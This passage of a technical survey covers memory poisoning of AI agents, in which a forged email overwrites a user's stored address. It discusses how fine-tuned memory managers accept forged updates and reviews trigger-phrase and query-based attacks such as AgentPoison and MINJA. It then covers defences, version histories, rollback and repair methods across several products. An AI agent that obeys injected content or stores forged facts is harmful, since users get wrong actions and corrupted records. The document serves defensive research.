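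| Manager (Qwen3-4B) | Answered with the new value after a genuine change | Selected the forged record |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.5% | 60.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 50.0% | 82.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 70.5% | 75.6% |

Fine-tuning made the manager much better at following real changes but also easier to fool with forged ones. This happened even though its training included examples of other people's claims that it should not treat as changes, and each stored record was labeled with its type of source. Louck's rule, which has software outside the model enforce such labels, would address this weakness more directly than further training on the same examples.

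Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common forgeries are. Let π be the share of reported changes that are forged, and take the earlier illustrative costs of 5 for missing a true update and 50 for a wrong overwrite. As a rough guide, treat the table's figures as the rates at which each manager acts on real and forged changes. The fine-tuned manager then has the lower expected cost if

(1 − π) × (0.705 − 0.295) × 5 > π × (0.756 − 0.603) × 50,

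which holds when π is below about 0.21. If a wrong overwrite costs 500, as it might for a delivery address, the limit drops to about 0.026, or one forged change in 38. An assistant that reads little outside text might stay below that limit, but an attacker who can send emails freely could push it over.

All these results come from models with three or four billion parameters, so they don't show how well a leading model of late 2026 would do. The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not adapt to the manager. The 59.6% attack success rate comes from only 47 attacked questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 72%.

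The test conversations also came from the same process as the training data, which may have made them easier. The fine-tuned manager correctly answered 68.1% of LoCoMo questions about changes the researchers had inserted, but 50.0% of those about changes already in the original conversations, although there were only 84 questions of the second kind.

### The cost on harmless traffic

Most of what an assistant reads is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can affect many users. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four simple defences when nobody was attacking. The experiment ran each set-up three times, using Mem0 with a small Gemini model, the first 150 turns of five LoCoMo conversations, and 255 questions.

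| Defence | How it works | Blocked or dropped | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Blocks turns containing any of eight patterns typical of hidden instructions | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance | Blocks turns that did not come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | A model judges each turn before storage | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 | 1.5% |
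| Reranker | A model judges each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 judgements | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four together | | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, but the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik does not treat the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes what Mem0 extracts from later turns, and such differences can shift scores by chance. In one conversation, accuracy rose by nine points under the provenance check even though the check had blocked nothing.

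The provenance check blocked nothing because LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's. This result therefore does not show how much the check would reduce performance in an assistant that also reads email.

The reranker's effect was larger than its accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator, who could not see whether the answers were right, examined 50 of the withheld memories, and Bhowmik decided the four cases the annotator was unsure about. The memory's content justified withholding it in only two of the 50 cases. Of the other 48 memories, 26 were relevant to the question, and withholding three of those turned an answer that had been right without the defence into a wrong one.

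Most of this did not show up in accuracy scores because the model could often answer without the missing memory. A measure that checks the selected evidence, such as ECA, would be more likely to reveal it. The reranker judged each memory afresh at every retrieval, without seeing the question or the original turn, so it could repeat the same mistake. Bhowmik suggests giving it that context but has not tested this.

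The study also shows how easily such a drop in accuracy can be misjudged. An earlier version reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but one model had answered the questions with the reranker and another had answered those without it. The change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

Bhowmik's defences were basic versions of published ideas, and stronger ones may interfere more with harmless tasks. In AgentDojo, an earlier test of defences against hidden instructions that Bhowmik cites, a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. Bhowmik's study also did not report separate results for turns in which someone's circumstances had changed, the turns a memory defence is most likely to mistake for an attack.

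### What a joint test needs

In the test of forged changes, every genuine change came from the person concerned and every forged one came from another source. A memory manager that accepted changes only from the user's own turns would get a perfect score, but it would also ignore genuine changes reported by others, such as a removal firm. A better test would include true and false claims from each source.

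| Source | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own session | Dana reports her move to Bristol | An intruder in her account reports a move to Hull |
| Email | The removal firm confirms the move to Bristol | A stranger reports a move to Hull |

The wording should be as similar as possible in all four cases, so that the manager can't use it to tell them apart. The manager would then have to rely on evidence that would be available in practice, such as the sender's history, a login from an unfamiliar device or Dana's other records. That evidence may not be enough to detect some intruders' messages, and for those the manager should ask for confirmation. The test should therefore count questions to the user as a separate outcome with its own penalty.

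After each message, the test should check what happened to the true record and whether the answer is right, and it should ask about both the current and earlier addresses. ECA covers much of this, but one combined score cannot show whether a manager failed because it lost Bristol or because it selected Hull.

The attacker should also be able to adapt. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) have a model repeatedly rewrite an attack, using a description of the target memory system and feedback from practice runs. This raised attack success by about 2% to 31%, depending on the system. In each of the benchmark's 155 task sequences, an attack appears once in a tool's output and the agent then keeps working. The benchmark also measures how many later tasks the attack affects and whether the agent still completes its ordinary work. In the 31 longest sequences, the agent starts with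 about 48 earlier conversations in memory and answers one LongMemEval question at the end. This checks whether memory still works, but 31 questions are too few to measure how well a system follows changes.

History length and search method both affect the results. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of background records from 50 to 500 in Mem0 and another memory system, attack success fell by 11 to 25 points and accuracy on clean tasks fell by 1 to 8 points, because the poisoned record and the useful ones both became harder to find. With 500 records in Mem0, a search based only on embeddings roughly halved attack success compared with one that also matched keywords. A comparison of two managers should therefore use the same search method and history length.

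A joint test also needs far more attacks than 47. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 380 independent cases, and the same number for each kind of source they want to report separately. They also need repeated runs, because in Zhao and colleagues' study, retraining the same manager from a different random seed changed the attack success rate by about eight points.

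## Which designs keep the overwritten memory recoverable?

The best of Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned managers still selected a poisoned record for 19% of attacked questions, so some hostile changes will get into memory. If the Hull email replaces Dana's Bristol address, she can recover the old address only if the store has kept it.

### What survives an update and a deletion

Memory stores treat old values in five main ways, and some products combine several of them.

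- Overwriting in place changes the text of the existing record, so the old text is gone.
- Retiring a record marks it as no longer current but leaves it in the store, as with an end date or *TOKI*'s audit row.
- An append-only log adds an entry for every change and never edits earlier entries. The software can rebuild the memory as it stood at any point by replaying the entries up to then.
- A version history keeps a copy of each record after every change to it.
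- A snapshot is a copy of the whole memory at one moment.

| Design | After an update to Hull | After a deletion of Bristol | Storage | Who can read the history | What an attacker must do to destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting in place | Only Hull | Nothing | Current records only | Nobody, as there is none | Cause one update |
| Retiring records | Hull, and Bristol with an end date | Bristol, if "delete" only retires it | One extra record per change | Anyone who can query the store, sometimes including the agent | Cause a true deletion |
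| Append-only log | Entries for both cities | Earlier entries, plus one for the deletion | One entry per change | Usually the developer | Gain write access to the log, or stay unnoticed until entries expire |
| Version history per record | Both versions | Depends on the product | One version per change | Developers with permission, and users in some products | Delete the record and wait, or stay unnoticed until versions expire |
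| Snapshots of the whole memory | The memory before and after | The memory before and after | A full copy each time | Whoever can restore a snapshot | Delete the snapshots, or cause a rollback that discards them |

An attacker can get the memory manager to update or delete a memory by sending a misleading email. Writing to a protected log requires more access, such as stolen credentials or a malicious program on the right computer.

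Snapshots cost the most to store. Suppose Dana's memory gains one 200-byte record at each of 1,000 writes. A log or a version history needs about 200 kB for this, while a full snapshot at every write needs

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 200 × 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 ≈ 100 million bytes,

or about 500 times as much. That is affordable for one person but comes to 100 terabytes for a million users. A snapshot system can avoid most of the cost by storing only the records that changed and pointing to the existing copies of the rest.

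### Revisions in Google's Memory Bank

Memory Bank, a Google service that stores memories for developers' AI agents, keeps a version history of each memory. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the service saves a revision whenever a memory is created or changed. Each revision is an immutable copy of the memory after that change. If a model generated the change from a conversation or document, the revision also holds the text the model extracted from that source before merging it with the existing memory.

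The extracted text can expose a false detail that an attacker has merged into a true record. The revisions of Dana's address might look like this:

| Date of revision | Memory after merging | Extracted text | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Dana lives in Bristol | Dana moved to Bristol on 1 March | Chat 310 |
| 20 March | Dana lives in Bristol and receives parcels in Hull | Dana receives parcels in Hull | Email 872 |

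The label is optional and the developer chooses its contents, so it is useful only if the application records the real source there. The developer can then filter a memory's revisions by label.

A developer can undo a change by calling a rollback command with the memory's name and the ID of the revision to restore. When a model updates or deletes memories, the service's response includes the ID of each memory's previous revision. An application that saves those IDs can reverse a bad write without searching for the right revision.

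Revisions last 365 days from their creation by default, and developers can set a different period. If the Hull email causes an update on Friday 20 March 2026, the Bristol revision of 10 March remains available until March 2027. If the email causes a deletion instead, Bristol's revisions remain available for at most 48 hours, so a developer who looks into the problem on Monday morning will be too late to recover them.

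Memory Bank's consolidation step deletes a memory if the model decides that new information invalidates it, so an email saying Dana has left Bristol might be enough to start the 48 hours. A deletion is also harder to notice than a false address, because Dana never sees a wrong value.

A developer can reduce this risk by copying revisions to another store before the 48 hours run out. If the application controls its own writes, it can also replace the text with "current address unknown" instead of deleting the memory. Bristol would then stay recoverable for the normal retention period.

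The 365-day limit can make a fact that rarely changes impossible to recover after an overwrite. Suppose Dana mentioned an allergy in January 2026 and the record has stayed the same since. Its only revision expires in January 2027. If an attacker overwrites the allergy in March 2027, the history will contain only the false value. Google Cloud mentions no exception for a memory's latest revision, so developers should extend the period for important, stable facts or keep their own copy.

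Developers can also switch revisions off, for everything or for a single request. If an intruder with access to the application's code or credentials did this for one hostile write, the Bristol revision would survive, but the history would not record the change to Hull. An email sender could do this only if the application let text from the email affect that setting.

### An undo button for the whole memory

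A version history works well if Dana knows which record is wrong. But if the email also changed her usual delivery times and her route to work, someone has to find and restore each record. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the whole memory at once, in response to a request such as "go back to before the Paris trip".

Every write goes through four steps in a single database transaction, so a crash cannot leave it half finished:

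1. The software adds the event, for example "I moved to NYC", to an append-only log with the time of recording.
2. It saves a snapshot of the entire memory as a new version.
3. It stores a short description of what changed, including the facts added, updated or removed.
4. It moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. The agent can read only the version at HEAD.

When the user asks for an undo, the software searches the descriptions twice, once by keyword and once by embedding. It combines the two rankings with the formula

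score = 1 / (k + keyword rank) + 1 / (k + embedding rank),

where k is a constant, commonly 60. A version that ranks first and third scores 0.032, while one that ranks first and fortieth scores 0.026, so the formula favours versions that do well in both searches. Another model then reorders the best candidates. The software restores the snapshot of the version that comes out on top and moves HEAD to it.

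The researchers tested this on LoCoMo and on MemoryAgentBench, the collection of tests that includes FactConsolidation. They loaded each full history, requested a rollback, and set tasks whose correct answers depended on the earlier state. The requests, which contained no dates or version numbers, came from templates such as "undo the update about…" and from a model's paraphrases of those templates. The next table shows how often each search method found the right version.

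| Method | LoCoMo: first choice | LoCoMo: in top five | MemoryAgentBench: first choice | MemoryAgentBench: in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 9.3% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 44.6% |
| Embeddings | 8.7% | 23.6% | 12.7% | 46.4% |
| Both combined | 12.0% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 53.8% |
| ChronoMem, with reordering | 20.5% | 38.9% | 33.4% | 60.2% |

The paper's text lists ChronoMem's MemoryAgentBench figures as 39.4% and 65.2%, which conflicts with the results table used here. On either set of figures, the system usually chose the wrong version. Some misses were close, with the chosen version within two steps of the right one in 31.2% of LoCoMo cases and 58.0% of MemoryAgentBench cases, but an error of one step is enough to restore a memory that still contains Hull.

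The researchers also compared a restored snapshot with three ways of asking a model to behave as if the later events had not happened. The ranges cover Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all small models.

| Method | LoCoMo questions (F1) | MemoryAgentBench questions (accuracy) | LoCoMo summaries (ROUGE-1) | MemoryAgentBench summaries (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo instruction only | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% | 0.04–0.10 | 0–3% |
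| Instruction plus full history | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% | 0.11–0.17 | 1–8% |
| Retrieved records, no restored snapshot | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% | 0.14–0.21 | 0–3% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% | 0.17–0.25 | 7–14% |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. ChronoMem did best on every task with every model, beating the strongest alternative by about ten percentage points on average. The near-zero scores in the first row suggest that those models received little of the conversation, so the other rows make a fairer comparison. Models of late 2026 might be much better at ignoring later events when told to. Even so, removing Hull from what the model can read is safer than relying on the model to ignore it.

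The more serious problem is that ChronoMem deletes every version later than the one it restores, which makes a wrong choice hard to reverse. If Dana asks to undo the Hull email and the software returns to February, it discards the snapshots that contain Bristol. The published procedure has no step that deletes log entries, so a developer might be able to rebuild the lost versions from them, but Su and colleagues describe no command for this. They leave branching histories, which would keep the later versions, to future work.

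Showing Dana the top five candidates with their dates would help, because the right version is among them almost twice as often as it is ranked first. The software should also save the current state before any rollback. Otherwise, a hostile document that persuaded the agent to "go back to when Dana lived in Leeds" could erase every later version in one step, which would do more damage than inserting a false address. None of the experiments included an attacker, so this risk is an inference from the design.

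ChronoMem updates any external search index after restoring its own database, and it does not guarantee that the update will succeed. A search could therefore still return Hull for a time. A rollback also does not reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a parcel.

### What other products let people restore

Anthropic's service for developers keeps deleted memories recoverable for longer than Google's does. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes an agent that reads and writes memories as text files, where each change creates an immutable version. The versions belong to the memory store, so they remain when a single memory is deleted. Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days. If an attacker deleted Dana's address on 20 March, the Bristol version of 10 March would be available until at least 9 April.

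Anthropic also keeps recent versions regardless of age. This should protect a fact that hasn't changed for years, though the company doesn't specify how many versions count as recent. There is no restore command, so the developer has to retrieve the old version and write its text back. The developer can set this write to go through only if the current text hasn't changed since they last read it.

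Each version also records who made the change. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* says this may be a user, an API key (a credential that software uses), a service account or an agent's session. If it was a session, the developer can look up what the agent was doing when it wrote the memory and perhaps find the Hull email. But Anthropic's *Memory Stores* says that a deleted store's memories and versions can't be retrieved, so anyone who can delete the whole store can remove all of this.

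Claude app users have fewer options. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how to read, edit, delete and export memories but describes no version history. Resetting the memory is permanent, and on Team and Enterprise plans the audit log omits members' edits. The closest thing to a backup is an exported copy, which Dana would have had to make before the attack.

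ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories, the older list of separate items, on some plans and platforms. OpenAI describes no equivalent for the newer, summary-based memory. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but not so that users can restore them. A history can also disappear along with the memories it covers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* quotes a person whose saved-memory panel went blank "with no history at all". Nobody suggested an attack in that case, but a backup stored separately would have helped.

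Amazon's AgentCore Memory separates raw conversations from the facts that a model extracts from them. AWS's *How it works*, from Amazon's cloud division, describes the conversation events as immutable, and AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory* says developers can keep them for up to 365 days. The extracted facts have less protection. AWS's *DeleteMemoryRecord* warns that deletion is permanent, and AWS also lists consolidation among the causes of deletion. HKU SPACE's *Building smarter AI agents*, an Amazon article republished by a Hong Kong college, says the service marks outdated memories as invalid "instead of instantly deleting them", but that wording doesn't specify how long the service keeps them.

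A developer can build a lasting history by having AWS send every change to a separate data stream, starting before the attack. According to AWS's *Memory record streaming*, a deletion notice contains only IDs, so the developer needs an earlier message to learn that the deleted record was about Bristol. That message includes the record's text only if the stream is set to send full text, because the other setting sends only details such as dates and IDs.

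The add-only method that Mem0 introduced in April 2026 keeps the old address in memory after a false update, so only the false one needs to be removed. Applications can still delete memories or set them to expire, and Mem0 suggests expiry or periodic cleanup for developers who need to limit the number of memories. A cleanup that keeps only the newest facts would delete the old address.

Mem0 also provides a history of changes to a single memory, with the old text, the new text and the conversation that led to each change. The conversation can show that a statement attributed to Dana came from an email she had pasted. The developer still has to write the old text back to restore the memory.

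### When a history can be trusted

An investigator who finds Bristol in an old version needs to know that nobody has altered the history. The first requirement is that the agent's credentials let it add entries but not change or delete them, because an agent that has read a hostile email may follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's design comes close to this, because the agent works with the memory files while developers reach the versions through a separate interface. The protection would fail if the agent also had an API key for that interface.

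The second condition is that the store stamps each entry with its own clock, so nobody can choose the system time. The examples in AWS's documentation pass in a timestamp when they create a conversation event, so "immutable and timestamped" doesn't guarantee that the time is right. The developer should record each event's arrival time separately.

An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, may still be able to alter the history. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same code. For a log with entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, the software computes

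h₁ = H(e₁), and then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ) for each later entry,

where ‖ means joining two texts end to end. If Dana's log has entries for Leeds, Bristol and Hull, the third code depends on all three. Someone who changes Bristol to Bath in the second entry changes h₂ and therefore h₃ too. An auditor who recomputes the codes will see that they no longer match the stored ones.

An intruder who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every code after the change. To prevent this, the software should regularly copy the latest code to a place where the intruder can't write, such as another company's server. Comparing the log with that copy also shows whether someone has cut entries off the end. If the software makes a copy once an hour, an intruder can alter up to an hour of entries undetected.

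Separate hashes don't give this protection. Anthropic, for instance, stores a hash of each version's content, which can show that a text has changed, but not if someone replaces both the text and its hash. A chain also can't restore anything. If an intruder deletes the Bristol entry, the chain reveals that something is missing, but the developer needs a second copy of the log to find out what. An intact chain can also contain false statements, such as the Hull email, which is a genuine entry about a move that never happened.

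### Keeping a history and honouring a request to erase it

The best history for undoing an attack keeps everything and lets nobody delete it, but this conflicts with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK has kept in its own law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the processing relied on. Exceptions include data that a company needs for a legal claim. A company might also argue that it needs the history to reverse attacks, but that argument is easier to make for a few days of history than for several years.

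If Dana asks the assistant to erase her time in Leeds, deleting the current record is not enough, because Leeds may also be in earlier versions, extracted text, snapshots, logs and backups. Every copy that would help restore the memory after an attack must also be erased. Google's 48-hour limit helps with this, since users who delete a memory can expect its revisions to become inaccessible soon afterwards, but the same limit applies when a misled model deletes the memory.

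A safer design would separate retiring a record from erasing it. The memory manager could retire a record and keep its history, but only the user could erase one, after confirming the request outside the conversation. Anthropic already separates the two for developers. Deleting a memory keeps its versions, while a separate command, redaction, removes an old version's content but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Developers can't redact a memory's current version, so an intruder with an API key would have to overwrite Bristol before redacting it. The history would then show that a redaction had taken place, but Bristol couldn't be recovered from it.

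Redaction also removes the content's hash, which could otherwise reveal a short text. Anyone who has the hash of "Dana lives in Leeds" can hash the same sentence with every British city and see which result matches.

Erasing an entry from a hash chain creates another problem, because an auditor can no longer recompute the codes without the missing text. Encryption avoids this. The software encrypts each entry before adding it to the log, builds the chain from the encrypted text, and keeps the keys elsewhere. To erase Leeds, it destroys that entry's key. The encrypted text stays in the log and in every backup, but nobody can read it, and an auditor can still verify the chain.

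How much data each key covers determines what the software can erase. If one key covers all of Dana's data, she can erase everything or nothing. If each record has its own key, she can erase Leeds and keep Bristol, but the software must then encrypt each record in a snapshot separately. AWS lets developers supply their own encryption key when they create a memory. If several users share that memory, destroying its key would erase everyone's data, so the application would need to add its own encryption for each user.

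Destroying a key erases only what that key encrypted. Summaries, embeddings and search indexes may still contain the information in readable form. AWS warns that its customer-managed keys don't cover the metadata attached to conversation events, so a sender's address stored there as provenance would remain readable. Copies of the key in backups must also be destroyed. Even then, someone who kept the encrypted text could read it if the encryption method were later broken.

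The keys also become a target, because an attacker who destroys the key to Dana's history makes Bristol unrecoverable in every copy at once, without touching the log. The service that holds the keys should therefore refuse requests from the agent and wait a few days before destroying a key, so that Dana can cancel a request she didn't make. The assistant should stop using the data during the wait, which immediately gives her most of the privacy she asked for.

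## How is a hostile overwrite found and undone without losing later true updates?

By the time anyone notices an attack, the memory has usually changed in other ways too. Suppose the memory manager accepted the Hull email on 20 March, and the following happened next:

- On 22 March the assistant looked for a grocery shop near Dana's supposed home and stored one in Hull as her preferred shop.
- On 25 March it sent a parcel to Hull.
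- On 2 April Dana told it about her new job.
- On 6 April she complained that the parcel had never arrived.

The two quickest repairs both leave the memory wrong.

| Repair | Home address | Preferred shop | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll the whole memory back to 19 March | Bristol | Hull shop removed | Lost |
| Delete only the Hull record | None since 15 March | Hull shop | Kept |
| Selective repair | Bristol | Hull shop withdrawn | Kept |

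The rollback loses the job because the snapshot is older than Dana's message about it. A rollback can also restore information she wanted deleted. If she had asked the assistant on 28 March to erase an old phone number, the 19 March snapshot would still contain it. Lin and colleagues therefore require a rollback to apply all current deletions and access restrictions to the memory it restores.

Deleting the Hull record keeps the job record but leaves the store with no current address, because accepting the email had also ended the Bristol record on 15 March.

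### How an overwrite comes to light

Dana's complaint is the simplest starting point, because the developer can look up which records the assistant used for the parcel. If nobody logged that, the search is harder. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for finding the responsible record when only the harm is known. It estimates how much each record influenced the harmful result, looks for records that fit oddly with the rest of the store, and ranks the suspects for removal. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, a version of this method removed only 31% of the faulty memories across 150 cases, even though it could consult the test's own answer checker. A developer can use such a ranking to decide which records to check first, but it isn't reliable enough to justify deleting them automatically.

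A developer can also search for overwrites before anyone complains, by listing every change in which an outside source replaced something the user had said. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, compared seven ways to clean a poisoned store. Removing everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. But removing a whole class of sources would also delete the removal firm's true email about Bristol, so for personal facts it is better to check the listed changes than to delete them all.

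Every automatic procedure in that test failed when false text had been merged into a true record, as in "Dana lives in Bristol and receives parcels in Hull". *memorywire*'s recovery tool sets such records aside for a person to review.

Later statements can also expose an overwrite. A question on 28 March about bin collections in Bristol would suggest that Dana had moved to Hull and back within days, which is worth checking with her. The manager shouldn't record a second move without asking her, because although that would restore the right current address, it would leave Hull in her history and hide the attack.

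Some overwrites, such as the deletion of an allergy, cause no visible failure until it is too late. For facts like these, the application can regularly show the user what has changed and where each change came from. The user has to review the changes while the old value still exists, which for a deleted memory in Google's Memory Bank means within 48 hours.

### Repairing Dana's memory step by step

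Each step of a selective repair depends on a link that the software must have stored earlier.

| Step | In Dana's case | Link the store needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the suspect write | The change to Hull on 20 March | From each change to its source and system time |
| List and withdraw what came from it | The Hull shop | From each derived record to the records behind it |
| Restore what it replaced | Bristol, with no end date | From the new record to the old one, including the old dates |
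| Keep independent later updates | The new job | From the job record to Dana's message of 2 April |
| Re-examine answers and actions | The parcel of 25 March | From each answer or action to the records it used |

The developer should search for the suspect write by system time, because the sender chose the date of the supposed move. After finding the email, the developer should check everything else from the same sender.

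**Undoing an overwrite includes listing and withdrawing the records derived from it.** Ordinary memory systems do this badly. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a software change. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records stayed in use. Its own method first withdraws every affected record, then rebuilds those that valid sources still support, and returns a record to use only after it passes a check. This method left no affected records in use, but that result follows from its design and assumes a complete set of links between sources and the records derived from them.

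The links between memories and their sources should be narrow. Lin and colleagues describe a system that counts everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%. If the assistant had summarised March and April together, the memory of Dana's job would appear to depend on the Hull email.

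**To restore what the overwrite replaced**, the store should record a correction, not a move. In a bitemporal store, the software ends the system time of the Hull row and the shortened Bristol row on 6 April, then adds a Bristol row valid from 1 March with no end date.

Restoring the old value also helps with the rest of the repair. In the *MEMOREPAIR* experiments on tool use, the method rebuilt 45% of the candidate records after a correction but only 22% after a deletion. On a second benchmark, the figures were 33% and 5%. A correction supplies a new value to build on. For example, the assistant needs to know where Dana lives before it can look for a shop nearby.

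**Independent later updates** stay in memory, such as Dana's job, which has its own source. Later changes to the same fact need more care. If Dana had also reported a move to Bath on 28 March, making Bristol current again would undo a true update. The correct history would be Bristol until 28 March and Bath from then on. The software can work this out by replaying the accepted changes to her address in order, leaving out the email and reusing any logged verdicts on the other changes.

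A record can also come from more than one source. A note about Dana's commute from Hull to her new job depends on both the email and her own message, so the assistant has to recalculate the commute from Bristol.

Answers and actions that relied on a hostile overwrite need to be re-examined too. The software in *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs each kind of record differently. It revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside to be rebuilt, and logs a compensating action for anything reversible. It records everything else as an effect it can't undo. For example, the assistant might still be able to redirect Dana's parcel, but it can't undo having given the courier the address. Li and colleagues warn that the software never repairs a derived record if nobody stored the link to its source.

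The assistant shouldn't simply repeat the original task with the right address, because Dana could end up paying for two parcels. In *ACRFence* (2026), researchers restored an agent to a point just before an irreversible action and let it continue. The agent duplicated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

### Which derived records really need repair?

Leaving the Hull shop in place measurably reduces accuracy. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant facts about an invented supply chain, some of them wrong, and let it store conclusions based on them. When they corrected a wrong fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

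Yet only about a quarter of the records derived from a corrected fact were wrong. A note that Dana lives in England, for example, is true whether she lives in Bristol or Hull. Whether a conclusion is still true depends on how its reasons combine. Suppose Dana belongs to a shop's loyalty scheme, and the assistant has noted that she gets free delivery there. The note is still true if the shop offers free delivery to anyone who is a member *or* lives in Hull, but it is wrong if the shop requires *both*.

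*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* uses a looser test that keeps a claim or plan if at least one unaffected source supports any part of it. This test could therefore keep a delivery plan because Dana had asked for a Saturday, even though only the hostile email supported the city. Chae and colleagues criticise this kind of test because it fails whenever a conclusion needs several reasons at once.

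They also found that the store doesn't need every link. They asked a language model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to about half of the records that the full set did, but to at least 95% of those that had become wrong. A random set of links of the same size led to only about two-thirds of the wrong records. The model's choices worked because they nearly always included enough memories to guarantee the conclusion, which then can't change unless one of those memories does.

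Even a careful repair may not last. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* tested a repair method on 150 cases. Given a list of the faulty memories, the method produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for a language model that judged what to repair. Both kept all the good memories, while clearing the store kept none. But when the researchers asked the last question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the method's recovered cases failed again, compared with 12.1% of the model's. Redoing nearly every step of the original task cut this failure rate to 7.1% but took about 24 model calls per case instead of 6. After a repair, the developer should therefore ask the assistant again where Dana lives and where to send a parcel.

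### PACMI and records that depend on a changed fact

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give each record one of four states, which avoids an all-or-nothing decision. When new evidence replaces a record, the software follows the links from the old record and changes the state of whatever depends on it. A record's state raises or lowers its score in searches about the present. The last column shows what might happen in Dana's case if her correction of 6 April were the new evidence.

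| State | When it applies | Score adjustment | Dana's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing behind the record has changed | +0.12 | New job |
| Needs verification | A changed record supports it | +0.04 | Preferred shop in Hull |
| Historical only | It is a decision that used an affected record | −0.10 | Plan to order from that shop |
| Superseded | New evidence directly replaces it | −0.22 | Home in Hull |

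PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. When changes were not spread along links, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The benchmark also supplied the links, which a real system would have to record or infer.

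The experiment gives clearer evidence against rewriting records in place. A method that did this answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps the original text, answered all of them correctly.

PACMI treats new evidence as true, so one hostile email could weaken many true records. On 20 March, it would have marked Bristol as superseded and cast doubt on everything that depended on it, such as Dana's choice of a Bristol dentist. The repair has to reinstate all of these records, so the store needs to log which change caused each new state.

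"Superseded" is also the wrong label for a false address. PACMI favours superseded records when a question is about the past, so the assistant might wrongly answer that Dana lived in Hull in late March. A hostile record needs a separate state that hides it from all ordinary searches but keeps it available to investigators. PACMI's software has such a state, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

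### Weakening suspect records gradually

If nobody knows which record is false, a system can reduce the influence of suspicious ones without deleting them. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe such a method, called DREAM. It adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and measures how well the record keeps its meaning and its place in searches. Records that do unusually badly gain suspicion and lose weight over repeated rounds. With the settings that worked best on a health-records agent, the rule is

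new weight = old weight × exp(−0.4 × (1 + 10 × suspicion) × (1 − usefulness)),

where suspicion and usefulness range from 0 to 1. A fully suspect record that has never proved useful keeps about 1% of its weight after one round.

On that agent, DREAM reduced the success rate of AgentPoison, the trigger-phrase attack, from 100% to 2%, and raised accuracy on harmless tasks from 71% to 85%. It also reduced the success rate of MINJA, which plants false records through ordinary-looking queries, from 91% to 2%.

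The Hull email differs from these attacks. "Dana lives in Hull" and "Dana lives in Bristol" have very similar embeddings, so noise should affect them in much the same way. DREAM also assumes that few records are malicious, and reducing the Hull record's weight wouldn't restore the Bristol record. Under the published rule, a record regains weight only if it passes the noise test and has proved useful, while all others lose weight. A true record that the assistant rarely needs, such as an allergy, could lose a third of its weight in each round without ever seeming suspicious.

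### How well agents repair their own memory

*MemSecBench* measures selective repair directly, in 310 cases from programming, daily life and office work. Each case has three stages:

- **Write:** the agent meets malicious content during an ordinary task and may store it.
- **Execute:** a later task tests whether the agent recalls the content and causes real harm with it.
- **Forget:** the agent receives a neutral request to check its memory for anything unsafe, with no hint about what to look for.

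The last two stages start from separate copies of the same poisoned memory. A repair succeeds only if the malicious content no longer guides the agent and all the required good memories remain. Ranking the bad record lower doesn't count if the agent could still act on it.

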